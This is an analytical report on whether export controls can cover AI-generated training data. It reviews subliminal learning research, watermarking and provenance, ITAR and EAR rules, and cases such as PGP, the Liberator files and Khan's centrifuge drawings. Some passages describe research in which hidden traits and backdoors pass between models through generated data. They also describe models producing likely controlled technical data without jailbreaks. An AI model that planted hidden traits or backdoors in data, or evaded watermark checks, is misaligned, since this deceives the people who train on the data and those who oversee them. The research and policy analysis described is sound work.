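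The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the instruction pushes the teacher's internal activity in a direction, and that the student learns the same push because it helps to predict the teacher's text. Part of that direction is specific to the base model, so the push is less helpful in a different model. Traits have passed between different models in experiments with ordinary prose, but people and models could often find faint hints of the trait by reading that text closely.

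Researchers dispute how robust these findings are. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that the standard method worked clearly in only one of four models and failed for a more complex message, that AI is superior to humans. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect comes from LoRA, a form of training that saves computing resources by adjusting only a small set of added weights. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

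Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) initially got a similar result in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a fully trained student named cats as its favourite 3% of the time, while a student trained with the smallest LoRA setting did so 87% of the time. But with 500,000 lists, the fully trained student also picked up the preference strongly. This seems to refute Nief and colleagues on that narrow point, but not their other finding that the trait often vanished when the opening instructions in the test differed from those in training.

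For export control, the most important factor is whether the teacher and student share a base model. Foreign recipients don't have access to Claude's or GPT's base model, so hidden transfer from those teachers is probably weak. Qwen and Llama are available to everyone, so a laboratory that has adapted Qwen could generate data for hidden transfer to another laboratory's copy. Most of the experiments concern simple preferences. Dubiński and colleagues reported in 2026 that learned capabilities and backdoors can also pass this way, but the extent is still unknown.

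The receiving country has at least as much to worry about as the sender, because a hostile supplier could plant a trait that no reader would see. Training a test student on the file first gives limited protection, since the cat experiment shows that the same data can have almost no effect under one training method and a large effect under another. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data came from and testing the model that wrote it.

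### Evidence at the border and evidence afterwards

A border check has to work on the file before it leaves the country. Of these methods, only the watermark test can do that, and it works well if the officer can open the file and has the right key. But the sender can encrypt the file, and the officer needs a key for every model that might have written the text. A negative result means little, because the text may come from an unmarked model or someone may have rewritten it. A positive result shows only that a certain company's model wrote some of the text, which doesn't distinguish training data from the AI-generated emails and reports that people routinely send abroad.

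Signed provenance records could help with honest exporters. Anthropic already attaches a signed note, in an open format called C2PA, to image files that Claude produces, though IBTimes UK points out that taking a screenshot or re-saving the file removes it. A dataset could have a similar record listing the model that generated it, the date and each later holder, tied to a digital fingerprint of the file. Changing one character would break the match, so nobody could pass off a different file under the same record. A smuggler would leave the record out. A government could make it an offence to export training data without one, but officers would then have to tell unrecorded training data from all other text, which has no records either.

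Tests on the trained model come too late to stop the transfer, because the recipient already has the capability and may have given others copies of the data. Test results can still support a penalty, a cancelled contract or a refusal of the next licence. That prospect may deter a company that sells its model openly, but it won't deter a military laboratory that never lets outsiders query its model.

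A trace in the student model also doesn't show how the text got there. A developer who collects web pages will pick up some of Claude's writing from public sites. A share of around 10% in a specialised training set, as in the API tests, would be hard to explain by web collection, but a small share might be innocent. To prove an illegal export, a prosecutor would need other evidence, such as account records or a witness, that a particular sender supplied the data after the rule took effect.

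### Who would hold the keys

Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that a company can publish its detector or keep it private and answer queries. Both options have drawbacks under an international agreement. With a public key, every customs office could run the test, but senders could also see which words to change, and anyone could forge text with another company's mark. With a private key, a Chinese office that wanted to know whether a seized file came from Claude would have to send the file to Anthropic and trust the answer.

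An international inspectorate could hold the keys instead. One leak would compromise every mark made with them, and the inspectorate could check private letters and government papers for AI authorship as easily as it checks datasets.

The key's owner has to commit to it before any dispute begins, no matter who holds it. Otherwise, in the test with decoys, an accuser could try a thousand keys and expect about one to match an innocent model at the 0.1% level. Depositing a sealed copy of the key before the model goes into service would prevent this. The test also needs fresh text from the teacher model under the real key and every decoy, so inspectors would depend on the company to keep an old model running or to generate the comparison texts in advance.

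These methods assume that the operator wants to find out where the data went, as a company does when it looks for customers who break its terms. But a state that secretly generates data for a partner abroad controls the software that would add the mark, and can turn it off. Inspectors would have to control that software on the permitted chips or check the recipient, for instance through proofs that a declared training run used only declared data.

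## Generated data under the US rules on technical data

An inspector who recognises a generated dataset can act only if sending it is against the law. Two sets of US export rules cover information as well as goods. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items, meaning civilian goods, software and know-how that also have military or similar uses.

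Three hypothetical datasets help to test these rules. Each contains 20,000 records that an AI model wrote at an American company. The missile set contains answers to engineering questions about one part of a missile's guidance system. The mathematics set contains worked solutions to general problems of the kind that raised scores on the AIME. The flaw set records a software agent's attempts to find security flaws in programs.

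### The link to a weapon

The ITAR controls "technical data", and the official text, eCFR's *Technical data*, gives the term four branches:

- information required to design, develop, make, operate, repair, test, maintain or modify a defence article
- classified information about defence articles and services
- information under an invention secrecy order, which stops publication of a patent application
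- software directly related to defence articles

The definition excludes general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles "commonly taught in schools, colleges, and universities", information in the public domain, and basic marketing descriptions.

A company's generated data is rarely classified or under a secrecy order, so its status usually depends on whether it is linked to a defence article. Defence articles are items on the US Munitions List, which covers missiles, military aircraft, warships and similar equipment, but not general-purpose language models. A dataset could be linked to a defence article if it contains information on how to build a listed weapon, or if training on it could produce software for one, such as a military drone's targeting system.

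*ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*, a 2026 guide from the law firm Friling Law, gives examples of both. In the firm's view, a training dataset may be technical data if it reflects the performance specifications of a listed weapon, encodes targeting parameters or includes results from simulations of controlled missions. Its classification depends on the information it contains, regardless of file type. This is only the firm's opinion, but an exporter who is unsure can ask DDTC for a formal ruling, called a commodity jurisdiction determination.

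### What "required" means

How much information the rules cover depends largely on the meaning of "required", since even school algebra helps an engineer design a missile. The ITAR doesn't define the word, but in the EAR, BIS limits it to the portion of a technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance.

The EAR's example of "required" technology involves a product that needs a licence only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. A manufacturer using techniques A, B and C can reach 399 MHz at most. Adding D and E gets the product to 400 MHz, so only D and E are "required", even though the factory uses all five.

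This reasoning fits training data well. Suppose that the list controlled any model scoring at least 50% on the AIME. The LIMO file raised a Qwen2.5 model's score above 50%, so the file would correspond to D and E, and the freely available base model to A, B and C. The same file left the older Qwen1.5 model far below 50%, so the file's legal status might depend on which base model the recipient had. No entry on either American list sets such a test score. But the existing wording could probably cover some generated data if a government first listed the model that the data helps to make.

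Many other countries apply nearly the same test. The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on common control lists for conventional arms and dual-use goods, and each state puts the lists into its own law. The Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) opens with general notes on technology and software, which apply across its categories. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items* (2025) makes the agreed dual-use controls binding in every EU member state.

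SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, quotes the group's definition of technology as "specific information necessary for" developing, producing or using a product. This information can take the form of technical data, including models, formulae, tables and instructions, and SIPRI concludes that technical data could conceivably include training data. Basic scientific research and information in the public domain are generally exempt. Member states share this wording but differ in how strictly they interpret it, so a dataset that needs a licence in one state may not need one in another.

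### Publication as a way out

Neither set of US rules controls published information, but they define publication differently. The ITAR definition of the public domain, which the customs reference site CustomsMobile reprints, lists eight routes. They include bookstores, unrestricted subscriptions, public libraries, patents, open conferences in the United States and releases that a government agency has approved, but not posting on a website.

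The EAR definition is much wider. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers any release to the public without restrictions on further dissemination, and expressly includes posting on the internet. A "computer-readable dataset" also counts as published when its author submits it to a journal, a conference or certain researchers with the intention of making it public.

Under the EAR, a company can take most datasets out of the rules by posting them online. Guha and colleagues posted their dataset, and readers abroad can download it without a licence. Certain encryption software and files ready for a machine to make a gun are exceptions and stay controlled after posting. Adding training data to these exceptions would invite free-speech challenges.

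Posting data online is a much less certain way to free it from ITAR control, because posting controlled data may itself be an unlicensed export. In 2015, DDTC proposed that information released without government approval should not count as public domain. Export Law Blog called this a Catch-22, since a picture of a B-52 bomber would stay controlled until an agency had authorised its release. The definition of public domain in force in February 2026 doesn't include the proposed condition.

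Research has a similar exclusion. The ITAR limits it to fundamental research at accredited American universities, while the EAR also allows it for companies if they intend to publish and have accepted no restrictions on publication. A company that decides to keep its results proprietary loses the exclusion. This makes sense if the aim is to protect a commercial advantage, because published data no longer gives one, but it is poorly suited to non-proliferation.

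### What counts as an export

Sending technical data out of the United States in any manner is an export under the ITAR. Releasing it to a foreign person inside the country is also an export, known as a deemed export. The ITAR and the EAR treat that person's nationality differently. If an engineer in California grew up as an Iranian citizen and later became a Canadian one, showing her the technical data is an export to both Iran and Canada under the ITAR, which counts every citizenship a person has ever held. The EAR counts only her most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so the export is to Canada.

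The ITAR also requires a foreign recipient to get permission before sending the data to another country, and generally before giving it to a new user in the same country. Assistance can also require a licence, even if no file is transferred. For example, an American who advised a foreign weapons laboratory on choosing training examples for a missile model might be providing a "defense service".

Encrypted files have had special treatment since a rule that the State Department issued in December 2019. The Federal Register (2019) explains that sending or storing properly secured technical data through foreign communications infrastructure is not an export. The current text, eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, sets these conditions:

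- The data is unclassified and stays encrypted all the way from sender to recipient.
- The encryption is at least about as strong as AES-128, a common standard.
- No third party receives the means of decryption.
- The recipient is the sender, a US person in the United States or someone with permission to receive the data.
- Nobody intentionally sends the data to, or stores it in, a proscribed country such as China, or sends it from one.

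The allowance lets a company keep controlled files on a server in Ireland. It doesn't let the company send them to an unlicensed Irish customer, and decrypting them for that customer would be an export. But both transfers look the same on the network. An officer who intercepts an encrypted file can't tell whether it contains controlled data or whether the recipient has a licence.

### The three datasets

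| | Missile set | Mathematics set | Flaw set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the Munitions List | Missile guidance | None | Only for certain military or intelligence tools |
| "Required" for a listed item | Probably some records | No | Varies from record to record |
| Taught or published already | Textbook material | Nearly all the principles | Flaws that someone has publicly reported |
| Likely ITAR result | Licence needed for part of it | No licence | Usually no licence, with hard exceptions |
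| Likely EAR result | Mostly irrelevant if the ITAR applies | Licence only for certain recipients, if at all | Possibly a licence for intrusion technology |

The missile set probably contains both controlled and uncontrolled records. A trace explaining how guided missiles steer towards a target may contain nothing that isn't in an engineering textbook. Another might give the settings and test procedure that make a particular sensor accurate enough for the weapon. If nobody has published them, that record closely fits the definition of technical data, even though a model wrote it in question-and-answer format. The ITAR also sets no minimum share, so one controlled record would still be controlled in a set with 19,999 harmless ones.

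Mistakes in the generated data complicate the review. A wrong measurement isn't required to make anything, and nearly half the answers in the s1 file were wrong. But an exporter would have to find out which answers were right before relying on this argument, perhaps by testing the part. Removing the doubtful records is easier and would also remove much of the danger, since a student model probably can't learn the missing facts from the records that remain.

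The mathematics set almost certainly falls outside the ITAR, because it consists of principles that universities teach and no listed weapon depends on it in particular. The exclusion for general principles exists to prevent controls on material such as calculus textbooks just because it might help someone design a missile. A government could object that the set improves a model that might give such help, but the same argument would apply to the textbooks.

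Its position under the EAR is a little less clear. Those rules cover information only if it meets the definition of "technology", which is information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Software is an item, so BIS could argue that a training corpus is information necessary to develop a model. If that argument succeeded, the mathematics set would be classed as "EAR99", the label for items that are subject to the rules but not on the control list. Most EAR99 items need no licence. However, Cremean (2025) points out in *AI Export Controls* that unlisted items of American origin remain subject to controls on end uses and end users, so the company might still be barred from supplying the set to a restricted Chinese laboratory. It could avoid even this restriction by publishing the set first.

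That leaves the mathematics set almost unrestricted, although it may well be the most useful of the three to a laboratory that wants a better general reasoning model.

The flaw set is the hardest case. BIS notes in its guidance that some Munitions List categories cover software and technical data with military or intelligence applications. Rollouts from a project to build a break-in tool for an intelligence agency could fall under those categories. Otherwise, the EAR is more likely to require a licence, because it controls certain technology for developing "intrusion software" (programs that defeat a computer's protections).

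The EAR allows vulnerability disclosure, which BIS defines as reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, so that it can be fixed. A company could therefore send a record to the maker of the faulty program. Selling the same record to a foreign laboratory as training data would not fix the flaw, so the allowance probably wouldn't apply.

Even then, much of a rollout is ordinary debugging that any programmer might do, and only a few steps may show how to break in. The legal status of some records can also change when the maker publishes the flaw and its repair, so an exporter who cleared the set in March might get a different answer for those records in June. The agent's method of finding the flaw may remain unpublished.

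### The Law Reform Institute's tests

*AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, a Law Reform Institute article in Just Security, argues that both sets of export control rules already cover what AI models write. The rules define information by its function and don't mention its author. A schematic of a missile guidance system is equally dangerous whether it comes from a leaked document or a chatbot.

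The institute worked with an ITAR expert who had analysed jurisdiction questions for DDTC to test whether current models could produce such information. They asked publicly available models from four leading American developers straightforward questions covering several categories of the Munitions List. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category. The testers used no jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, so a determined user could probably have obtained more.

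The test was a proof of concept. The team didn't build anything to check the answers, and it kept the categories secret to avoid helping people evade the rules. The result therefore doesn't show how often models produce controlled information or how much of it works. But because anyone who can get one such answer can ask for thousands, the result makes a missile dataset like the one imagined here quite plausible.

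When a customer in China asks a model a question and receives data in reply, the institute argues that the customer is the recipient, not the exporter. It concludes that the most defensible reading treats the company that built the model and gave the customer access as the exporter, at least when one company does both and keeps the weights private. Under the EAR, the exporter is the person in the United States with authority to determine and control the sending, and the company can screen users and block answers. Civil penalties don't require fault, so a successful jailbreak wouldn't automatically excuse the company.

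DDTC and BIS hadn't issued authoritative guidance on the question when the institute wrote, and a developer could reasonably reply that it never chose to send that answer. Oddly, the institute's position also implies that if a Chinese laboratory collects 20,000 answers through a paid connection, the American developer has made 20,000 exports, perhaps without noticing. If an American customer instead collects the same answers and emails the file to China, the customer appears to be the exporter of the file, just as an engineer who emails drawings abroad is.

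The institute gives three reasons why it isn't enough for a developer to show that its model learned from public web pages. A model can combine scattered facts, or reason beyond them, and produce information that no source contained. Some training material was never public in the sense the rules require, especially under the ITAR, which lists the routes by which information enters the public domain. And an answer to one customer isn't a publication, even if anyone can use the model.

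The argument about combining facts is the least settled for generated data. If every measurement in a record appears in some library book, an exporter can argue that the record only repeats the public domain. The ITAR definition sets no threshold for how much original combination turns public facts into new technical data. Reasoning traces consist largely of such combination, so this question would come up often.

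The institute says that an expert needs hours to classify information, and that the answer also depends on the recipient's location and nationality. It concludes that developers can't do this reliably for every chat, and that blocking whole technical fields would severely limit their products.

A finished dataset is easier to handle in one respect, because its owner can choose the recipient and review the file before sending it. But at one hour per record, reviewing DeepSeek's 804,745 examples would occupy about 400 people for a year. In practice, a model would have to sort the records and flag the suspicious ones for an expert.

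Generated data also creates a risk inside laboratories, where many engineers are foreign nationals and unreleased models may have fewer safeguards. The institute recommends the technology control plans that universities and defence companies already use, with logs of model use, staff screening and restricted access to files. Laboratories would do well to apply these controls first to shared drives that hold unreviewed rollouts.

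### What a dataset's preparation reveals

SIPRI's 2026 analysis finds that training data isn't "inherently enabling", but that developers have to structure, label, reduce and extend raw data before it works well. These choices gradually reveal what the finished model is for, so a licensing officer could study how developers prepared a dataset to judge whether the dataset is required for a controlled item.

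The technical data rules work best for military data. SIPRI observes that many arms producers collect and label their own data or commission a proprietary set, which makes the link to a weapon easier to establish. Thousands of infrared images labeled by tank type have few civilian uses. The rules work less well for off-the-shelf datasets, which developers design for many applications but can still end up in a weapon.

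The purpose of generated data can be easier to establish than that of other data, because somebody had to write the prompts. If the prompts ask about a guidance sensor and the filter keeps only the answers that improve the sensor's accuracy, the purpose is clear. The prompts and filters for a general reasoning set show only that its maker wanted correct answers to hard problems. Senders can also delete the prompts and filter settings before exporting the file.

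SIPRI adds that most transfers are intangible, so authorities have to rely on audits and digital forensics to find violations. Some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters.

### The conviction of John Roth

The case of John Roth shows what it takes to punish someone for exporting technical data. Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, consulted for Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a small company with an Air Force contract. The project used plasma, an electrically charged gas, to control the flight of military drones. The Sixth Circuit's appeal opinion, *United States v. Roth* (2011), describes the case in detail.

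Roth wanted two graduate students to work with him, Xin Dai from China and later Sirous Nourgostar from Iran. The company objected to Dai's involvement, and they agreed that Dai would work at the university without the controlled data, but he eventually gained access to the project's weekly reports. When Roth proposed Nourgostar as a replacement, a university administrator referred him to Robin Witherspoon, the university's export control officer. Roth told her that the subject was in the public domain. She concluded that the data was controlled and warned him not to take any of it on an upcoming trip to China.

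In May 2006, Roth flew to China with a printed weekly report, a flash drive of project reports and a laptop. The laptop held a proposal for another weapons project, and all but one of the proposal's pages were marked as export-controlled. Nobody opened the electronic files during the trip. Roth also had Dai send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email address. A jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, fifteen counts of unlicensed export and one count of wire fraud, and the appeal court upheld the verdict.

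Roth argued that the data wasn't yet about a military aircraft, because the next tests would use a commercially available one. The court rejected this because the project's final objective was a military drone, and the rules cover every stage of such a project. Unlike the mathematics set, rollouts that a contractor generates to train a drone's targeting model also have a military objective, so by the same reasoning they would probably be technical data long before the model was used in flight.

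A criminal conviction requires a wilful violation, and the Sixth Circuit held that Roth only had to know that his conduct was unlawful. It rejected his argument that he had to know that the item was on the Munitions List. The prosecution could prove that he knew his conduct was unlawful because he had signed a contract acknowledging the controls, and both his business partner and the university's officer had warned him about taking data to China.

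In Roth's case, investigators knew who carried the files, which files they were and which project had produced them. A Defense Department witness could testify that the weekly and quarterly reports were controlled. A prosecutor with a case about generated data might have none of this evidence. An unlabelled set of reasoning traces may pass through several accounts, and its sender can say that it looked like homework, which could well be true. Civil penalties don't require proof of intent, but an agency would still have to show that a particular person exported particular controlled information.

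Roth would get little help from today's encryption allowance, incidentally, because it excludes data that someone intentionally stores in China.

### Four ways to define a controlled dataset

To control generated data for the ability it gives a model, a government would have to add to the law, most simply with a new entry on the dual-use list. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets conditions for new US controls on emerging technology. According to Cremean, regulators must consider the technology's development abroad, the control's effect on development at home, and how well the control would limit the technology's spread. She argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective and that any new ones should be narrow. The case for controlling generated data is weak on all three considerations whenever a good open model can write an equivalent file.

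An entry could describe the data's content, which is the approach that best fits existing law. SIPRI suggests new entries for particular sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, with technical parameters to help classify the associated training data. For weapons, pathogens or break-in tools, a content rule would target the dangerous material directly. It would do little about general reasoning, because a trace that greatly improves a student model can look like any other solved problem. Reading the content would also miss hidden traits. A rule could instead use the measured improvement in a standard student model, following the logic of the 400 MHz example, but the result would still depend on which student was chosen.

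Another option is to control whatever a sufficiently capable model writes. The EAR already covers some goods because of what produced them. In August 2026, its text still contained a rule of this kind for certain model weights trained abroad on listed chips, although the government had dropped the wider plan behind it. Honest exporters would find a control on model output simple to apply, because a company can tell from its own logs which model wrote a file.

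But the same model also writes emails, contracts and homework, and a rule without further conditions would cover all of them. It would not cover open models such as QwQ-32B, and a sender could evade it by having a second model rewrite the text. Under the EAR, foreign technology that contains controlled American technology worth up to 25% of its total value is generally exempt for most destinations. A thousand excellent traces mixed into a large foreign corpus might fall within that limit and still provide most of the training benefit.

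A definition by purpose would cover data that someone makes or sends in order to train a model. It would exclude ordinary documents without having to specify subjects or file sizes. But purpose is hard to prove, because a sender can call a dataset a test, a teaching aid or a customer's archive. The existing rules on "specially designed" goods offer a partial remedy. They require an exporter who says that a product was for general use to support this with documents from the time of its development, such as contracts or marketing plans. A dataset rule could require the same, which would help against companies that keep records but hardly at all against a person carrying data on a memory stick.

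The government could also restrict transfers to specified recipients, such as military laboratories or companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List of restricted parties, without defining the data. This would burden research least, because most senders would only have to check a name. Existing catch-all controls work much like this. Those SIPRI describes cover unlisted technology for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in countries under a United Nations arms embargo. However, a recipient can hide behind an intermediary, and BIS would first have to determine that general training data is "technology".

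The most workable rule would probably require a licence for generated data when the sender knows, or has good reason to know, that a restricted organisation will use it for training. Narrow control-list entries could cover data on dangerous subjects sent to anyone else. Both controls would need to address publication, because a sender could otherwise avoid them by posting the file publicly.

A much broader entry would stop much ordinary research and trade. If it covered all reasoning traces from leading models, an American laboratory might need licences before its foreign engineers could read their own team's data, and a university couldn't easily share a mathematics dataset with a partner in Europe. SIPRI warns that controlling every transfer of widely applicable training data would seriously disrupt AI development and commerce.

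A broad entry can have broad exceptions. BIS lets companies send most encryption products to most destinations without an individual licence once they have met the reporting requirements. The same arrangement for generated data would give the government information about large transfers without stopping them. It would also produce a very large number of reports on harmless files, and the people of most interest to the government wouldn't file any.

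An American entry would bind mainly American exporters unless other states copied it. States usually coordinate such controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which decides by consensus and includes both the United States and Russia. The European Commission (2025) reports that Russia's behaviour since its invasion of Ukraine has made agreement there difficult. EU members have nevertheless accepted commitments to control additional items, which the Commission has added to the common EU list. A group of willing states could add generated data in the same way, but files could still leave through any country that stayed out.

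## Encryption programs, gun blueprints and centrifuge drawings

Governments have tried to keep files from crossing borders before. In the 1990s the United States treated encryption programs as munitions, and since 2013 it has tried to keep blueprints for printable guns off the open internet. Earlier, in the 1970s, a Pakistani engineer took secret drawings of uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands. All of these files leaked, but the consequences differed greatly.

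### PGP leaves the country

In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. The ITAR then listed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a State Department licence. Zimmermann explains in *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann* that a Senate bill had called for trap doors in secure communications equipment, and that he gave PGP away so that it would spread before such programs became illegal.

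PGP spread around the world and became the usual way to encrypt email. The Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years, and its officers detained and questioned him at an airport near Washington in November 1994. He maintained throughout that he hadn't put the program on the internet himself. In January 1996, prosecutors declined to charge anyone over the posting, according to IEEE Cipher's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted* quotes Simson Garfinkel, who wrote a book about PGP, as saying there was still no clear ruling on whether putting software on the internet counted as exporting it.

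Meanwhile, Zimmermann had found a legal way to export PGP. The State Department had already let a textbook containing encryption code leave the country, and he expected that banning a book anyone could find in a library would be politically difficult. In March 1995 MIT Press published all of PGP's source code, the version of a program that people write and read, as a $55 book in a typeface that scanners could recognise. The publisher had asked the State Department in January to confirm that the book was exempt, but never got an answer. Zimmermann heard informally that the three agencies involved couldn't agree.

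Foreign booksellers stocked the book anyway. In *new source of PGP sourcecode*, Hortmann (1995), a mathematician at the University of Bremen, described scanning it to rebuild the program. Volunteers repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in 1997 with PGP 5.0, whose code filled 12 volumes and 6,000 pages. They bought the books in the United States and took them to Norway. According to the project's own account, quoted in Financial Cryptography (2008), the work took more than 70 people over 1,000 hours. The finished code appeared on a University of Oslo website in August 1997.

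All this work did little to make PGP more available. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported that a copy of the new version was already on a Dutch server while the volunteers were still scanning. The volunteers' copy was useful because it was legal, so companies and universities could use it without worrying about where it came from.

The same trick would be easier with a small training set. At 3,000 characters to a page, the s1 set of 1,000 reasoning examples would fill about 10,700 pages, less than twice the length of PGP 5.0. The scanning would also need less care. One misread character can stop a program from working, but s1 improved the model trained on it even though many of its answers were wrong. DeepSeek's full set would need more than five million pages, so printing is practical only for small, carefully chosen sets.

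### Paper, disks and the courts

The government's different treatment of paper and disks soon led to a lawsuit. Philip Karn, an engineer, had asked the State Department about the textbook, Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*. According to his *Amended Complaint*, the department ruled in March 1994 that the book, including its 115 pages of code, was in the public domain, but expressly excluded two disks containing the same code. Several of the programs were already on foreign websites. Karn asked for a ruling on a disk, and the U.S. State Department (1995) confirmed that it was a defence article.

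Government lawyers argued that code on a disk was easier and more reliable to use than code on paper. This was true, but the printed code could be typed into a computer in a few days. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Richey ruled for the government and complained that such cases involved the courts needlessly. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 because the rules had changed.

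Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle and set it out in an academic paper, a program, and English instructions that translated the program almost line by line. The State Department first told him he needed a licence for all three, and later exempted only the paper. Instructions in plain English could therefore be controlled as a munition if they were precise enough for a reader to write the program from them.

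President Clinton moved export control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department in December 1996, but the new rules still treated posting code online as an export. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, Judge Fletcher (1999) held for a divided Ninth Circuit panel that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline, and applicants couldn't appeal to a court. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the government relaxed the rules first.

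Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but might need a licence for the same chapter in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Martin (2000) held for the Sixth Circuit that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. He added that national security can outweigh that protection, but only if the government shows that the harm is real and that the rule would reduce it. He sent the case back to the lower court to reconsider it under the relaxed rules, so this case also ended without a final answer.

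### The relaxation of 2000

In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed American companies to sell any encryption product to private customers abroad and to sell retail encryption products to foreign governments. Pressure from software companies, which were losing sales to foreign competitors, probably mattered at least as much as the lawsuits.

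The old rules failed to stop people who wanted PGP, but most companies obeyed them and sold deliberately weakened products overseas. Many of these products used 40-bit keys, and in 1995 a researcher in France found one such key in eight days on borrowed computers. Some web servers still accepted weak export keys in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could exploit them. The rules kept strong encryption out of ordinary products for several years and considerably weakened security. A licence rule for generated data would probably have the same uneven effect, holding back vendors with sales departments and lawyers much more than anyone determined to get a file.

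Some encryption controls survive. The current rule, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, keeps published encryption software under the Commerce Department's rules unless it meets certain conditions. Since 2021, authors of most open-source projects have had to notify the government only if the cryptography is non-standard. Some advanced products still need a licence for certain foreign governments. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2002) loosened the rules further, it kept restrictions on states it listed as supporters of terrorism.

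### The Liberator files

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted the design of the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make. Within two days people had downloaded the files more than 100,000 times. The State Department then asked the company by letter to take the files down while officials decided whether the ITAR covered them. The company complied, but copies were already on file-sharing sites.

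It sued in 2015, arguing that the government was censoring its speech. A Texas court refused to suspend the controls during the case. The Fifth Circuit upheld that refusal in 2016, citing the public interest in national security and the permanent harm that unrestricted export might cause. It did not have to decide whether the files were speech.

The government then reversed its position. According to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight* (2019), government lawyers told the court in April 2018 that printed weapons posed unique threats to world peace, but later that month agreed to a settlement allowing the company to publish. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued to stop this, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked publication at the end of July.

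In January 2020 the government tried again by moving most civilian firearms, along with their design files, from the ITAR to the Commerce Department's rules. Twenty-two states won an injunction that kept the files under the ITAR. The Ninth Circuit lifted it in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (Nelson, 2021), holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions. The files came under the Commerce Department's rules on 26 May 2021.

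The Commerce rule covers files posted online that a machine can use directly to make a complete gun, or the frame or receiver that holds a gun's working parts. The Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021) explains that the rule also covers design files that software can convert with "no or minimal additional information". Anyone posting such a file needs a licence first. *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key*, an analysis by the gun-control group Everytown, cites the states' argument that the move to Commerce would effectively deregulate the files. The government denied this, and the rule does keep the most usable files under licence. But it can't recover copies that people already have. 3D Printing Industry's *U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security imposes EAR restrictions* noted at the time that gun designs seemed as common as ever on sharing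 sites.

The same article mentions that in 2019 the printer manufacturer Dagoma and an advertising agency distributed fake gun files that didn't work. Someone could similarly flood sharing sites with bad training data. But a recipient with a few GPU hours could test each file on a small model and keep the good ones.

New Jersey went further than the federal government. Since November 2018 it has been a crime to send such files to anyone in the state who isn't a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. Defense Distributed now screens its customers and refuses New Jersey residents who lack a federal firearms licence and anyone outside the United States. It also challenged the law and lost in the Third Circuit in February 2026. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), the company asked the Court in August to hear the case, and New Jersey filed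 its opposition on 25 November. At the start of December the Court had not decided whether to hear it.

### The centrifuge drawings

Most nuclear weapons programmes need enriched uranium, which contains more of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A gas centrifuge separates the isotopes by spinning uranium gas at very high speed in a thin tube called a rotor. In the early 1970s Urenco, a company created by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, had some of the best centrifuge designs in the world. The three governments classified them, so leaks fell under secrecy law as well as export control.

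Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 for a Dutch engineering firm that served Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 the firm lent him to the enrichment plant at Almelo for about two weeks to translate German documents on an advanced centrifuge. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the conviction two years later because he hadn't properly received the summons.

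Khan built Pakistan's enrichment plant, and he and his associates later sold what they knew. Iran bought drawings and sample parts in 1987. North Korea and Libya bought from them later, and Libya also received plans for a nuclear weapon. Khan's network could sell the same drawings repeatedly because it gave each buyer a copy and kept the original.

Libya's case shows how little a country can do with drawings alone. It started buying in earnest in 1997, received some complete machines and ordered 10,000 more of an advanced type. The network had to manufacture the parts, and used a factory in Malaysia, where Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer, supervised the work. In October 2003 American and British intelligence traced a shipment to a German-owned vessel, the BBC China. The owner agreed to divert it to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts. In December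 Libya announced that it was giving up its weapons programme. Inspectors found many parts for the advanced machines but almost none of the rotors, which are among the hardest parts to make.

The seizure made denial much harder, but Libya also had other reasons to give up. It had begun secret talks with Britain and the United States months earlier and wanted relief from sanctions. Intelligence agencies also had sources inside the network, and Tinner himself reportedly worked with the CIA.

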